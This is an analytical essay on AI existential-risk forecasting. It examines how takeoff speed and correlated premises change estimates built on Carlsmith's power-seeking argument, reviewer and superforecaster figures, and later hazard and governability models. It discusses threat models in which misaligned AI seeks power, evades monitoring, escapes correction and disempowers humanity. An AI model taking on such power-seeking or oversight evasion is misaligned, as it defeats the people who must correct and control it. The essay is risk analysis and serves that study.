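Forecasters can publish how they expect new information to change their forecasts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* does this for a debate that the Forecasting Research Institute organized between people concerned about AI and skeptics. The two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved much towards the other. Answering one of the most important short-term questions they identified would close the gap by only about one point on average. Readers can therefore see that the groups will probably still disagree after the answer is known, which the two forecasts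 alone would not show.

### Recalculating the 5%

The same method can show how much Carlsmith's estimate might change. Suppose that he failed to make his later premises properly conditional, and that his percentages for premises 3, 4 and 5 are really averages over fast and slow takeoffs. Give a fast takeoff a 30% chance and choose figures for each speed that keep his averages:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Average |
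|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 (alignment difficulty) | 55% | 33.6% | 40% |
| Premise 4 (power-seeking) | 85% | 56.4% | 65% |
| Premise 5 (disempowerment) | 70% | 27.1% | 40% |

The other three premises stay as they were, and multiply to 49.4% (65% × 80% × 95%). If speed affects only premises 3 and 5, the total is:

49.4% × 65% × (0.3 × 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.336 × 0.271) = 5.8%

If it affects premise 4 as well:

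49.4% × (0.3 × 0.55 × 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.336 × 0.564 × 0.271) = 6.6%

So the original 5.1% would be too low by at most 1.5 percentage points. I think even this overstates the error, because Premise 3 is mostly about a technical fact, and a rise from 33.6% to 55% is a lot to attribute to speed.

The supposition may also be false. Carlsmith explained his 65% for premise 4 partly by saying that the probability "goes up a lot" once one assumes premises 2 and 3, so he was at least trying to condition on them. In his three-premise version, he also merged the last three premises into one and gave it 20%, although his separate figures multiply to 24.7%. If he had conditioned too weakly in the longer version, we might expect the merged figure to be higher. This is weak evidence, because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives and he tried to keep the two versions consistent.

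The figures for each speed differ much more than the totals do. With speed in all three premises, the risk is 16% in a fast takeoff and 2.5% in a slow one. Someone who learned that takeoff would be fast should therefore more than double their estimate, even though allowing for speed had barely changed it before.

### The most that correlation can do

A stronger common cause than the one in the table would raise the total further, but only up to a limit. Take 100 futures in which premises 1 and 2 are true. Premise 3 is true in 40 of them, so premises 3, 4 and 5 can't all be true in more than 40, however closely they are linked. In general, several things can't all happen more often than the least likely of them happens. The ceiling on the total is therefore:

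65% × 80% × 40% × 95% = 19.8%

To reach it, alignment difficulty would have to lead to disempowerment every time. If a fast takeoff has only a 30% chance, takeoff speed couldn't link the two that closely. Even if all three premises were certain in a fast takeoff, keeping their average probabilities the same would make them much less likely in a slow one, and the total would be about 15%.

Updating the 65% for premise 1 because APS systems look much closer now than in 2021 would not raise the ceiling much. Even setting premises 1, 2 and 6 all to 100% raises it only to 40%.

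An estimate of 10% or 15% could differ from Carlsmith's purely because its author thinks the premises are more strongly correlated. Stronger correlation alone could not explain an estimate of 65% or more, because the six premises can't all be true together more often than the least likely one is true, and Carlsmith gave two of them 40%. Soares's quick estimates of 77% and 69% must therefore reflect a different view of the premises themselves, unless much of the risk comes from routes outside the argument. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* calls the 5% "much too low" and sets out disagreements with the report's reasoning.

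### Carlsmith's own sensitivity test

Carlsmith's high-end numbers gave about 40%, and his low-end numbers gave about 1%. The high-end result can exceed the 20% ceiling because the high-end numbers change the averages as well as how they combine. He also gave each premise a range of possible probabilities and had a computer draw from them at random. This produced a narrower range of totals, but he noted that it failed to capture "certain sorts of correlations".

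Suppose that each of three premises has a probability of either 20% or 80%, and the estimator considers the two figures equally likely. If all three are low, the product is 0.8%, and if all three are high, it is 51.2%. When a computer draws each figure separately, each of these outcomes occurs only one time in eight. The other products lie in between, and the average of all the products is 12.5%. But if a single unknown fact, such as takeoff speed, makes the three figures either all high or all low, the product is always 0.8% or 51.2%, and the average is 26%. Drawing the figures separately would then make the range look too narrow and, in this example, the average too low.

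Even so, the range from 1% to 40% is far wider than the 1.5-point effect of speed calculated above. Studying the least certain premises would improve the accuracy of the total more than arguing about which premise speed belongs in. Placement matters more when the estimate has to be updated as takeoff forecasts change.

### Independent draws in "Dissolving AI Risk"

Drawing the figures separately can change the result much more when they come from people who disagree. Alex Bates's 2022 contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* used this method and put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%.

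Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk. They gave probabilities for six steps based on Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. To exclude misuse, Bates added one of these steps, that people would not deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task. The average answers multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

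Bates thought these averages hid the most important feature of the data, which was how widely the answers varied. The essay borrows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilizations. A computer generated 5,000 forecasts. For each one, it picked an answer to each of the six questions, possibly from a different respondent each time, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were at least 50%.

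Low forecasts are common because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise the product. Bates concluded that the risk is probably low, with some chance that it is very high.

The headline figure of 1.6% also depends on how Bates averaged the 5,000 forecasts. Their ordinary mean was about 9.6%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each probability to odds (a 20% chance is odds of 0.25), multiplying all the odds together, taking the 5,000th root, and converting the result back to a probability. There are reasons to combine different forecasters' opinions this way, but if the forecasts describe different kinds of world we might live in, the ordinary mean is the right one. In the invented example, the risk is 48% with a fast takeoff and 9% with a slow one, and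 catastrophe happens in 20.7% of futures. The geometric mean of odds, using the same probabilities of fast and slow takeoff as weights, would give 16%, which is too low.

*A model based approach to AI existential risk* (2023), which fits similar distributions to the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, also recommends the mean when someone needs a single number for a decision. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric version and considered the spread of results more important than any average.

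A reader of the essay objected to the independent draws. If one forecaster gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Drawing each step at random from either forecaster gives a mean of 2.6%, because only one combination in 64 takes all six answers from the second. The method treats each forecaster's six judgments as unrelated, when the two probably disagree about something more basic that affects all six.

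Bates called this the strongest argument against the method and offered two replies. First, respondents' answers to different questions were correlated more than chance would explain, but the correlations mostly involved the question about alignment. Second, merging some of the steps, so that the computer made fewer separate draws, still left many low-risk results.

A third check gave the objection more support. Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead of mixing them with other people's. The mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Some of the difference may come from questions that people left blank. Bates judged that assuming independence might lower the result by about half, and found this tolerable because the estimate was only meant to be right to within a factor of ten. But by this measure, mixing the answers removed almost half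 of the mean risk, which I think is too much for anyone using the mean to ignore.

The check doesn't show how much of the correlation comes from takeoff speed, because the survey didn't ask about speed. Some respondents may have given high answers throughout because they expected a fast takeoff. In that case, the mixed forecasts combine one person's assumption of a fast takeoff with another's assumption of a slow one, as multiplying separate averages does. Other respondents may have given high answers because they are generally pessimistic, and their answers would then reflect their temperament more than how misalignment and correction are linked.

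### Tests to run and report

An estimator who has put probabilities on the premises can run the following tests and publish the results with the total:

- Calculate the risk for each band of takeoff speed. At a workshop on the model built from Carlsmith's premises, participants found premise 4 hard to judge because they had to add up very different worlds, including a takeoff too fast for any response and a slow one in which every system was misaligned. Separate figures let readers see what the estimator assumed about each.
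- Multiply the risk in each band by that band's probability and check that the results add up to the published total. If the third estimator in the first table had published 20.7%, this check would have exposed the mistake, because 31% and 12% average to 17.6%. It would not have caught the second estimator, whose two errors cancel out.
- Remove speed from one premise at a time, replacing its different values with the average given the earlier premises. Report how far the risk changes in each band, even if the total stays the same.
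- Vary each premise alone across its plausible range. In Bates's survey, the 14 self-described experts gave a 76% chance that dangerous AI would go on to disempower humanity, against 57% for all respondents. Substituting the experts' figure for that step alone raises the 18.7% total to 24.9%, more than half of the way to the experts' 29.6%.
- Write down a direct guess at the total before multiplying, and try to explain any gap. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a discussion of the comments Carlsmith received, Garfinkel was surprised that his premises implied only 0.4%, since he would have predicted closer to 2%. Kokotajlo said his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than his product. A gap doesn't show which figure is wrong, but it is a reason to check whether the later premises were conditional on the earlier ones.
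- When combining several people's estimates, multiply each person's own answers first and average the totals afterwards. This keeps whatever links each person had in mind, including any that come from takeoff speed.

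## How Carlsmith's report and its reviewers placed takeoff speed

Carlsmith discusses takeoff in his chapter on correction and assumes no particular speed. But his reasons for three of the six percentages depend on speed, though he mentions takeoff by name in only one of those three.

### Speed in the six premises

Carlsmith bases the 65% for premise 1 on forecasts of AI progress, the 80% for premise 2 on how useful planning seems to be, and the 95% for premise 6 on a brief judgment about what disempowerment would cost humanity. Takeoff speed plays no part in these explanations. It does matter to the other three:

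| Premise | Credence | Reason that depends on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | 40% | Some people may knowingly deploy systems that could be misaligned, including in rapidly changing circumstances |
| 4. Power-Seeking | 65% | He expects a good number of warning shots first, so the premise requires people to respond to them inadequately |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | A trillion dollars of damage need not grow into disempowerment, especially in a slower takeoff |

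The rapid change in premise 3 doesn't have to come from AI. A war or a pandemic could also tempt people to use a system they don't trust, or put it in situations nobody has tested it in. So we can't tell from the premise's wording how much of the 40% depends on takeoff.

Carlsmith's reply to Soares suggests that it depends on takeoff more than the report makes clear. Soares expected researchers to have only the time between the first sufficiently capable system and somebody's reckless deployment of one. Carlsmith expected years of work with systems advanced enough to reveal the real problem, with increasingly useful help from AI tools. A very fast takeoff would leave no time for that work. He also listed takeoff speed among the things he was more optimistic about than Soares, and said that together these gave him significant doubt about many premises that Soares put above 90%. He therefore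 treated speed as a factor affecting several premises, though he never gave it a probability.

Premise 4 depends on speed because warning shots help only if people have time to act on them. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff should consider how much of Carlsmith's 35% chance that this premise is false depends on a timely response before adopting that figure.

An estimate for premise 5 should use the probability of a slower takeoff given that premises 1 to 4 are true. In the invented figures used earlier to recalculate the 5%, the chance of a slow takeoff starts at 70%. It falls to 49% among futures where premises 3 and 4 are true, because misalignment and a trillion dollars of damage are both more common in fast takeoffs. Carlsmith doesn't mention making this adjustment.

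Takeoff speed also affects the estimate through the argument's 2070 deadline. Suppose APS systems first appear in 2060. Premise 5 is true if they disempower humanity in five years but false if they take fifteen, although people end up just as powerless. A slow takeoff can therefore lower the estimate merely by moving the catastrophe past the deadline. Carlsmith notes that later dates would raise his numbers. Anyone estimating the eventual risk should remove the deadline before deciding how much safer a slow takeoff is.

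### Reasons that appear twice

Carlsmith doesn't appear to count any effect of speed twice. In premise 3, rapid change affects whether developers can build and recognize an aligned system. Premise 4 concerns responses before the trillion dollars of damage, and premise 5 concerns responses after it. Any one of these three could fail without the others failing.

Garfinkel's review similarly separates warnings during development from warnings after deployment. In his summary of the argument, developers might create a misaligned system without first seeing clear "red flags" in less advanced ones, which helps explain why such systems get built. Early disasters and close calls after deployment belong to a later step, where they might not be enough to prevent disempowerment. Carlsmith replied that this was basically what he had intended. The same kind of evidence can therefore affect both premises,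 as long as the estimator keeps the two kinds of warning separate.

Human caution, which has little to do with takeoff speed, is a better candidate for double counting. Carlsmith expects regulation, market pressure and fear of personal harm to make people cautious, and he gives this as a reason for doubting both premise 3 and premise 4. But if premise 3 is true, misaligned systems are attractive to deploy despite those pressures. The pressures could still lead people to monitor the systems or limit their use, so some reduction in the probability of premise 4 is reasonable. If he lowered it by 10 percentage points too many, it should be 75%, and the total would rise from 5.1% to 5.9%.

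He also repeats a reason for pessimism, that some developers will be less responsible than others and put pressure on the rest. If he gave that too much weight in premise 4, the error would go in the opposite direction. His explanations are too short to show whether he made either error.

### What the appendix can check

The three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix gives 65% for possibility, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for everything that follows. These multiply to 4.55%, which he rounds to 5%.

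The two products are similar, but the shorter argument should give the higher one. Its three premises are true in every future where all six premises are true, and also in some futures without strong incentives to build APS systems. Yet its product is lower than the 5.14% from the six-step version. For the two arguments to be consistent, the last of the three premises would need a probability of at least 22.6% instead of 20%.

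This mismatch of about 0.6 percentage points is small for someone whose central estimate varied between 1% and 10%. But the largest effect of speed in the earlier recalculation was only 1.5 points, so agreement to within a few points is weak evidence that Carlsmith allowed for speed properly. Even a bigger mistake might not show up, because he did not judge the second set of probabilities from scratch.

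The shorter version has no boundary at a trillion dollars, which prevents an estimator from using the same response to a warning shot to lower two separate premises. But a reader can't see which part of the 20% would change in a fast takeoff.

The appendix also has two versions that ask for the probability that each premise is false. Their numbers are the original ones subtracted from 100%, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is necessarily about 95%. Carlsmith included them because some people think it is more virtuous to be skeptical and give low probabilities to whatever claim they are shown. Soares pointed out that this does not fix the multiple-stage fallacy. In these versions people are safe if any one premise is false, so someone who answers 50% every time gets a 7 in 8 chance of safety with three premises and 63 in 64 with six.

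### The reviewers' figures

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews, and twelve reviewers allowed it to publish theirs. Besides those already introduced, the twelve included the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace, the AI researcher Neel Nanda, and two anonymous reviewers. The fifth column below gives the product of each person's figures for premises 3, 4 and 5.

| | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Premises 3–5 multiplied | Stated total by 2070 |
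|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95%, given only premise 1 | 95% for premises 4–6 together | – | 90%, including premise 6 | Above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 64% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 54% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 26% | 12% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 28% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 21% | 2% |
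| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | No figure | Above 80% | Far below 1% | – | Below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00015% | 0.00002% |

The totals poorly reflect what people thought about misalignment and correction. Wallace's 2% is less than half of Carlsmith's 5%, but he thought premises 3 to 5 were twice as likely to all be true as Carlsmith did. His total is low mainly because he gave only a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070.

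The figures for premise 5 can also mislead, because they make the anonymous engineer, who gave it 90%, look far more pessimistic about correction than Aschenbrenner, who gave it 20%. The two disagreed much more about when correction would work than about whether it would. The engineer expected warning shots and the reactions to them to prevent trillion-dollar failures, and so gave premise 4 only 10%. Aschenbrenner expected people to stop the systems after that much damage. Multiplying the two premises gives 9% for the engineer and 13% for Aschenbrenner.

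### Where the reviewers put speed and warning shots

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for premises 3 and 4 but halved premise 5, largely because he thought correction would fail only after an explosive takeoff or long-lasting deception. That puts takeoff speed in the correction premise. But he also thought dangerous APS systems would arrive well after other very capable AI, giving people more experience and better tools, and he said this order of events mattered for both alignment and correction. He still left premise 3 at 40%, so his numbers don't show how much he thought the order affected alignment.

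His 20% is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 40%, because he mostly counted only disempowerment by badly misaligned systems. He left out cases where the AI's goals were slightly wrong and people might not much mind its taking over. He then gave premise 6 a probability of 50%, and said it would have been lower if he had included the milder cases in premise 5. This is a good way to avoid counting one reason twice, since readers can see which cases he had already removed.

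Even if speed accounted for the whole difference on premise 5, it would explain only part of his disagreement with Carlsmith. His total is about a tenth of Carlsmith's. The difference on premise 5 lowers it by a factor of 2, his lower figure for premise 1 by 2.6, and his doubts about premise 6 by 1.9. With Carlsmith's figure for premise 1, his total would be about 1.3% instead of 0.5%.

Soares let time affect both the misalignment premise and the correction premise. He thought people would have so little time before deployment that they could fail even if alignment wasn't extraordinarily hard. His doubts about warning shots concerned what happens after deployment. He gave alignment difficulty a probability of 95% without assuming strong incentives, but 90% in a quick six-step version that did assume them. Since he also gave strong incentives a probability of 100%, the two figures should have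 been the same. The 5-point difference may just come from choosing numbers quickly, and it is a reason not to read much into small differences between reviewers.

Kokotajlo thought that much of the case for optimism depended on warning shots, or was at least correlated with them, and he saw many ways that suitable ones might never occur. This would make warning shots a factor in several premises. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, below his stated 65%, and in the discussion of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he gave the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason for being more pessimistic than that product. More pessimism about correction can't close the whole gap, because premises 1 to 3 multiply to 52%, and the total would be no higher even if premises 4 to 6 were certain. Either his figures for premises 1 to 3 were also too low, or some of the 65% comes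 from routes outside the six premises.

Nanda wanted warning shots split out as a variable of their own. Suppose that, given premises 1 to 3, people get a clear and timely warning in 60% of futures. These invented figures show what would follow:

| | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a timely warning (60%) | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Without one (40%) | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Average | 66% | 46% | 34.2% |

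Multiplying the averages for premises 4 and 5 gives only 30.4%, which is too low because a trillion dollars of damage is evidence that no timely warning came. Nanda's variable would prevent this mistake and give takeoff speed an obvious place, since an estimator who came to expect a faster takeoff could lower the 60%. But people might respond less effectively in a fast takeoff even after a timely warning, so the 50% and 30% might have to rise too. One of the anonymous reviewers added that warnings might come from people misusing AI. In that case the world could start to prepare before any misaligned system had misbehaved.

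Lifland's main complaint was that Carlsmith asks how catastrophe could happen, rather than how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. One such state might combine an agreement among the major developers to slow down, AI systems that watch for dangerous ones, and a great deal of alignment research. The slowdown would reduce realised takeoff speed, which would help with both alignment and correction. Carlsmith thought estimating the chance of reaching a good future was too broad a task for his report, but he agreed that it was important to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity.

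Lifland also thought that the catastrophe framing led people to underestimate the danger from having many developers. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Carlsmith expects more developers to become able to build APS systems over time, unless someone prevents it. A slow takeoff could increase this part of the risk, because more developers would catch up before the world reached a safe state. None of the reviewers gave separate figures for fast and slow takeoffs, so we can't tell from their percentages whether this effect outweighs the benefit of having more time.

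### Correlations between people

A forum post from 2023 tested whether reviewers who gave one premise a high probability also tended to give the others high ones. Their probabilities were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. The post suggested that a general belief in discontinuity linked premises 3 and 5. Someone who expects sudden jumps in what AI can do may think both that alignment methods will suddenly stop working and that AI will be able to take over before people can react.

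The author warned readers to put almost no trust in this result. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more of the 15 would be positive only 0.4% of the time, but that calculation assumes the correlations are independent. They all come from the same few people, and one person who gives very low answers throughout can make many of them positive. The author had also divided Soares's merged figures among the premises, and openly wondered whether the post would have included the result if it had been the opposite.

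The link between premises 3 and 5 is fairly strong even without those adjustments. Among the eleven people in the table who gave separate percentages for both, including Carlsmith, the correlation is about 0.81. It falls to 0.70 without Thorstad, whose answers were extremely low. The correlations for premise 4 are much less stable. They are 0.20 with premise 3 and 0.32 with premise 5, but rise to 0.62 and 0.80 without the anonymous engineer.

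None of this shows that any one reviewer conditioned badly. In the earlier example, misaligned systems come into use in 60% of fast takeoffs and 30% of slow ones, and correction then fails in 80% and 30% of those cases, respectively. A reviewer certain of fast takeoff would answer 60% and 80%, and one certain of slow takeoff would answer 30% and 30%. Their answers would be perfectly correlated, yet both would have multiplied correctly, because neither is uncertain about speed. If ten reviewers all gave fast takeoff a 30% chance and forgot that misalignment is evidence of it, each would answer 39% and 45%, giving a total about 3 percentage points too low. Their answers would be identical, so no correlation between them would reveal the mistake.

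Speed may not cause the correlation, since the post's explanation concerns discontinuity instead. Carlsmith told Soares that how easy alignment is and how well civilization responds seemed to him mostly unrelated as facts about the world. He thought they were more likely to be connected through a question about whom to believe, such as whether Yudkowsky is right about AI in general.

The correlation does matter to someone who is unsure which reviewer to trust. Suppose a reader accepts premises 1 and 2 and gives Kokotajlo and Garfinkel equal weight. The average of their figures for premise 5 is 62.5%. But Kokotajlo's figures put the probability that premises 3 and 4 are both true at 67.5% (75% × 90%), while Garfinkel's put it at 7.5% (15% × 50%). If both premises turn out to be true, the reader should then give Kokotajlo's view nine times as much weight as Garfinkel's, which raises the probability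 of premise 5 to 88.5%. The forum post similarly argues that people who see several surprising things happen should move towards the view of whoever expected them, even without fully understanding that person's reasons.

It also matters when combining the reviews. Averaging the eleven people's answers to each premise and then multiplying gives 16% for premises 3 to 5. Multiplying each person's answers first and then averaging the products gives 21%.

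### The superforecasters' answers

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their forecasts. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the medians from the final round in May:

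| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Power-Seeking | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment and far more optimistic about what would follow. Given the first three premises, his estimates for premises 4 and 5 multiply to a 26% chance of disempowerment, while their medians multiply to 1.25%.

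Their six medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their median total of 1%. Such a gap can arise even if everyone reasons correctly, because medians don't have to multiply to the median total. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One answers 20% and 90%, another 90% and 20%, and the third 20% for both. The median answer to each premise is 20%, and these multiply to 4%, but the forecasters' own totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. So although the gap in the survey looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, it doesn't establish that respondents committed it. The survey also included a question asking whether their product differed from their direct estimate.

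Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. The written arguments had not changed his views much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less well established. His estimate also already took into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. He was even less inclined to defer on premise 6, since whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics.

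The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200, if such AI exists by 2070. They gave a 40% chance that it will exist by then, which implies a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200, compared with their estimate of 1% by 2070. The two questions define the AI differently, but we would expect such an increase if some catastrophes take until after 2070 to happen.

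The superforecasters' published medians limit how dangerous they could have thought a fast takeoff was, even though the medians don't include a forecast of takeoff speed. Suppose they would have given a fast takeoff a 30% chance if the first three premises were true. Even if slow takeoffs never led to disempowerment, the 1.25% would mean that only about 4% of fast ones did. Working backwards from their 1% total instead gives about 20%. So anyone who accepts the superforecasters' numbers and thinks correction would usually fail in a fast takeoff must also think a fast takeoff is very unlikely.

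## Estimates that make speed or available time an explicit variable

Carlsmith's reviewers each gave a single set of probabilities covering takeoffs of every length. Several newer estimates vary the time available, so a reader can see how the risk changes with it. In most of them, something else changes too, usually the effort people put into safety.

### Time and political will in Greenblatt's plans

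*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations that differ in how much time and political will are available for safety work. Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which would give the world ten years and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D relies on a small team with limited compute and minimal support from its company, and in Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

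The 68-point gap between these figures does not measure the effect of a fast takeoff. The default speed could be the same in every plan, because Plan A's takeoff is slow only if governments slow it. Available time and willingness to slow down also depend on each other, since a lead gives no extra time to a company that keeps racing. For Plan C, the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that rivals are 1 to 12 months behind and that the leader's managers would make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

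To separate the two, an estimator would need the combinations that the plans leave out, such as ten years in which almost nobody works on safety. Suppose the risks were as follows, with the 60% and 45% invented:

| | Plan E's effort | Plan A's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Plan E's time | 75% | 45% |
| Plan A's time | 60% | 7% |

Adding time first lowers the risk by 15 points, and adding effort then lowers it by another 53. In the opposite order, effort lowers it by 30 points and time by 38. Time lowers the risk more when it is added second because people are already there to use it. With other figures for the cases that have only time or only effort, time could account for nearly all of the gap or nearly none.

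Greenblatt's percentages also combine misalignment with failed correction, because an AI takeover requires both. An estimator can multiply each plan's risk by the probability of that plan and add the results, but should not then multiply the total by a correction premise, since that would count failed correction twice.

### Takeoff length in a hazard model

Time is easier to isolate in a mathematical model, where one can change it and hold effort fixed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows AI from the Automated Coder to a system that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At each moment there is a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophic failure or loss of control, given that none has happened yet:

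hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. If H is the sum of both hazards over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

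A slower takeoff therefore raises risk by exposing the world to each level of AI for longer, and lowers it by letting researchers learn more before the next level arrives. If every system were equally dangerous per month, and training new ones added no danger, a longer takeoff would only add months of risk. In Gan's main scenario, learning matters more than exposure because more capable systems are much more dangerous and eight months of ordinary safety research halve the hazard at every later level. Three companies racing at full speed get through takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common limit on capability research extends takeoff to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%.

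Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses much the same scenario to study a company that devotes all its compute to safety before it starts developing stronger AI. Together the two papers show how time and effort combine:

| Path | Length of takeoff | Compute spent on safety | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 18 months | 5% | 75% |
| Race with a required safety share | Set by the race | 25% | 54% |
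| Twelve-month pause | 30 months | 5% | 40% |
| Safety first, then development | Up to 30 months | 100% at first, then all that development can spare | 8% |
| Common limit on capability research | 69 months | 5% | 4% |

The 8% is for a case where safety research is less productive than in the other rows. Five times the safety compute lowers the risk by 21 percentage points if companies keep racing, and twelve more months at ordinary effort lower it by 35. But extra compute does little partly because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning happens without any dedicated compute, and that quadrupling the compute only doubles the other half.

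These percentages are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the 40% all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan used the 40% to set how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. In the example, the risk falls to 40% because outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, but Gan attributes the same fall to a twelve-month pause. Some of the benefit credited to time may therefore come from the assessors and the cap, the same difficulty as in Greenblatt's plans. The 4.1% extends this one judgment from 12 extra months to 51.

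Gan's equations allow AI to speed up safety research, but the estimates also assume that researchers learn equally fast each month however capable AI becomes. If Rohin Shah is right that AI can accelerate alignment research about as much as capability research, researchers would learn much more in 18 months of fast takeoff than Gan assumes, and the gap between 75% and 4.1% would shrink. Because the estimates leave out this acceleration, they aren't evidence against Shah's argument.

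Gan and Greenblatt also seem to differ on how much extra time reduces risk. At Gan's rate, ten years of safety research before takeoff would divide the later hazard by about 30,000, leaving a risk far below 1%. Greenblatt still estimates a 7% risk with ten years and strong cooperation. One possible explanation is that more research would not solve some problems, or that each further year of research helps less than the last.

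The starting risk matters as well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the same twelve-month pause to lower figures, keeping the proportional cut in H:

| Risk at full speed | Risk with a twelve-month pause | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| 25% | 10.1% | 14.9 points |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 points |

The paper notes that surveys report median risks of 5% to 10%, but that these estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff. If a fast takeoff is more dangerous than a slow one, using a survey median as the full-speed risk would understate that risk and undervalue the pause.

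Gan's single hazard combines misalignment with the failure to correct it. It rises with capability because stronger systems are both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better at escaping control. Safety knowledge likewise includes ways to align systems and to test them. Step hazard and state hazard are each already a chance of catastrophe, so they cannot serve as the misalignment premise and the correction premise, respectively. To divide the hazard, Gan would need separate estimates of how often dangerous systems appear and how often people stop them.

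### Measuring progress in AI labor instead of months

A fast takeoff is less worrying if people's ability to control AI grows equally fast. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between AI's capabilities and the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt it, which widens when capabilities grow faster than that capacity. They give no figures because neither quantity has an agreed scale. They also warn that control may still be sufficient while the gap is widening, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

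EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026) puts numbers on a similar contest. EleutherAI, an AI research group, divides the AI labor that helps build future AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Uncooperative labor tends to make later systems harder to oversee and to pass that tendency on. The model has three main processes:

- Leakage is the accidental production of uncooperative AI by people and cooperative systems. About 6% of their work leaks in this way.
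- Both pools reproduce, because new systems inherit much from the systems and methods that built them. EleutherAI's central assumption is that they do so equally well.
- People and cooperative AI detect misbehavior and fix it, while uncooperative AI develops ways to evade them. At the start, they detect half of the misbehavior and have fixed about 28%.

The uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25% on the central path, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Halving the leakage would keep the share below 10%, as would tripling the monitoring effort or fixing known problems about six times as fast. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain inputs at random, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. The other 65% of runs crossed a somewhat arbitrary line, and that figure depends on how widely EleutherAI chose to vary each input, so it is not a probability of catastrophe.

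Calendar time doesn't affect these paths, because the model's clock advances with the amount of AI labor. Suppose there are 100 units of AI labor, 5 of them uncooperative, and the next 100 units include 30 uncooperative ones. The share is then 35 out of 200, or 17.5%, whether the doubling took five months or ten. In the equations, one factor sets how quickly both pools grow, and it cancels when EleutherAI calculates how the share changes for each unit of growth:

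change in share per unit of growth = uncooperative part of new production − current uncooperative share

(The full model adds a constant for how quickly new systems replace old ones.) For takeoff speed to cancel out, everything else in the model, including monitoring and evasion, must also keep pace with AI labor. EleutherAI points out that a process tied to calendar time would not cancel, so takeoff speed would matter again.

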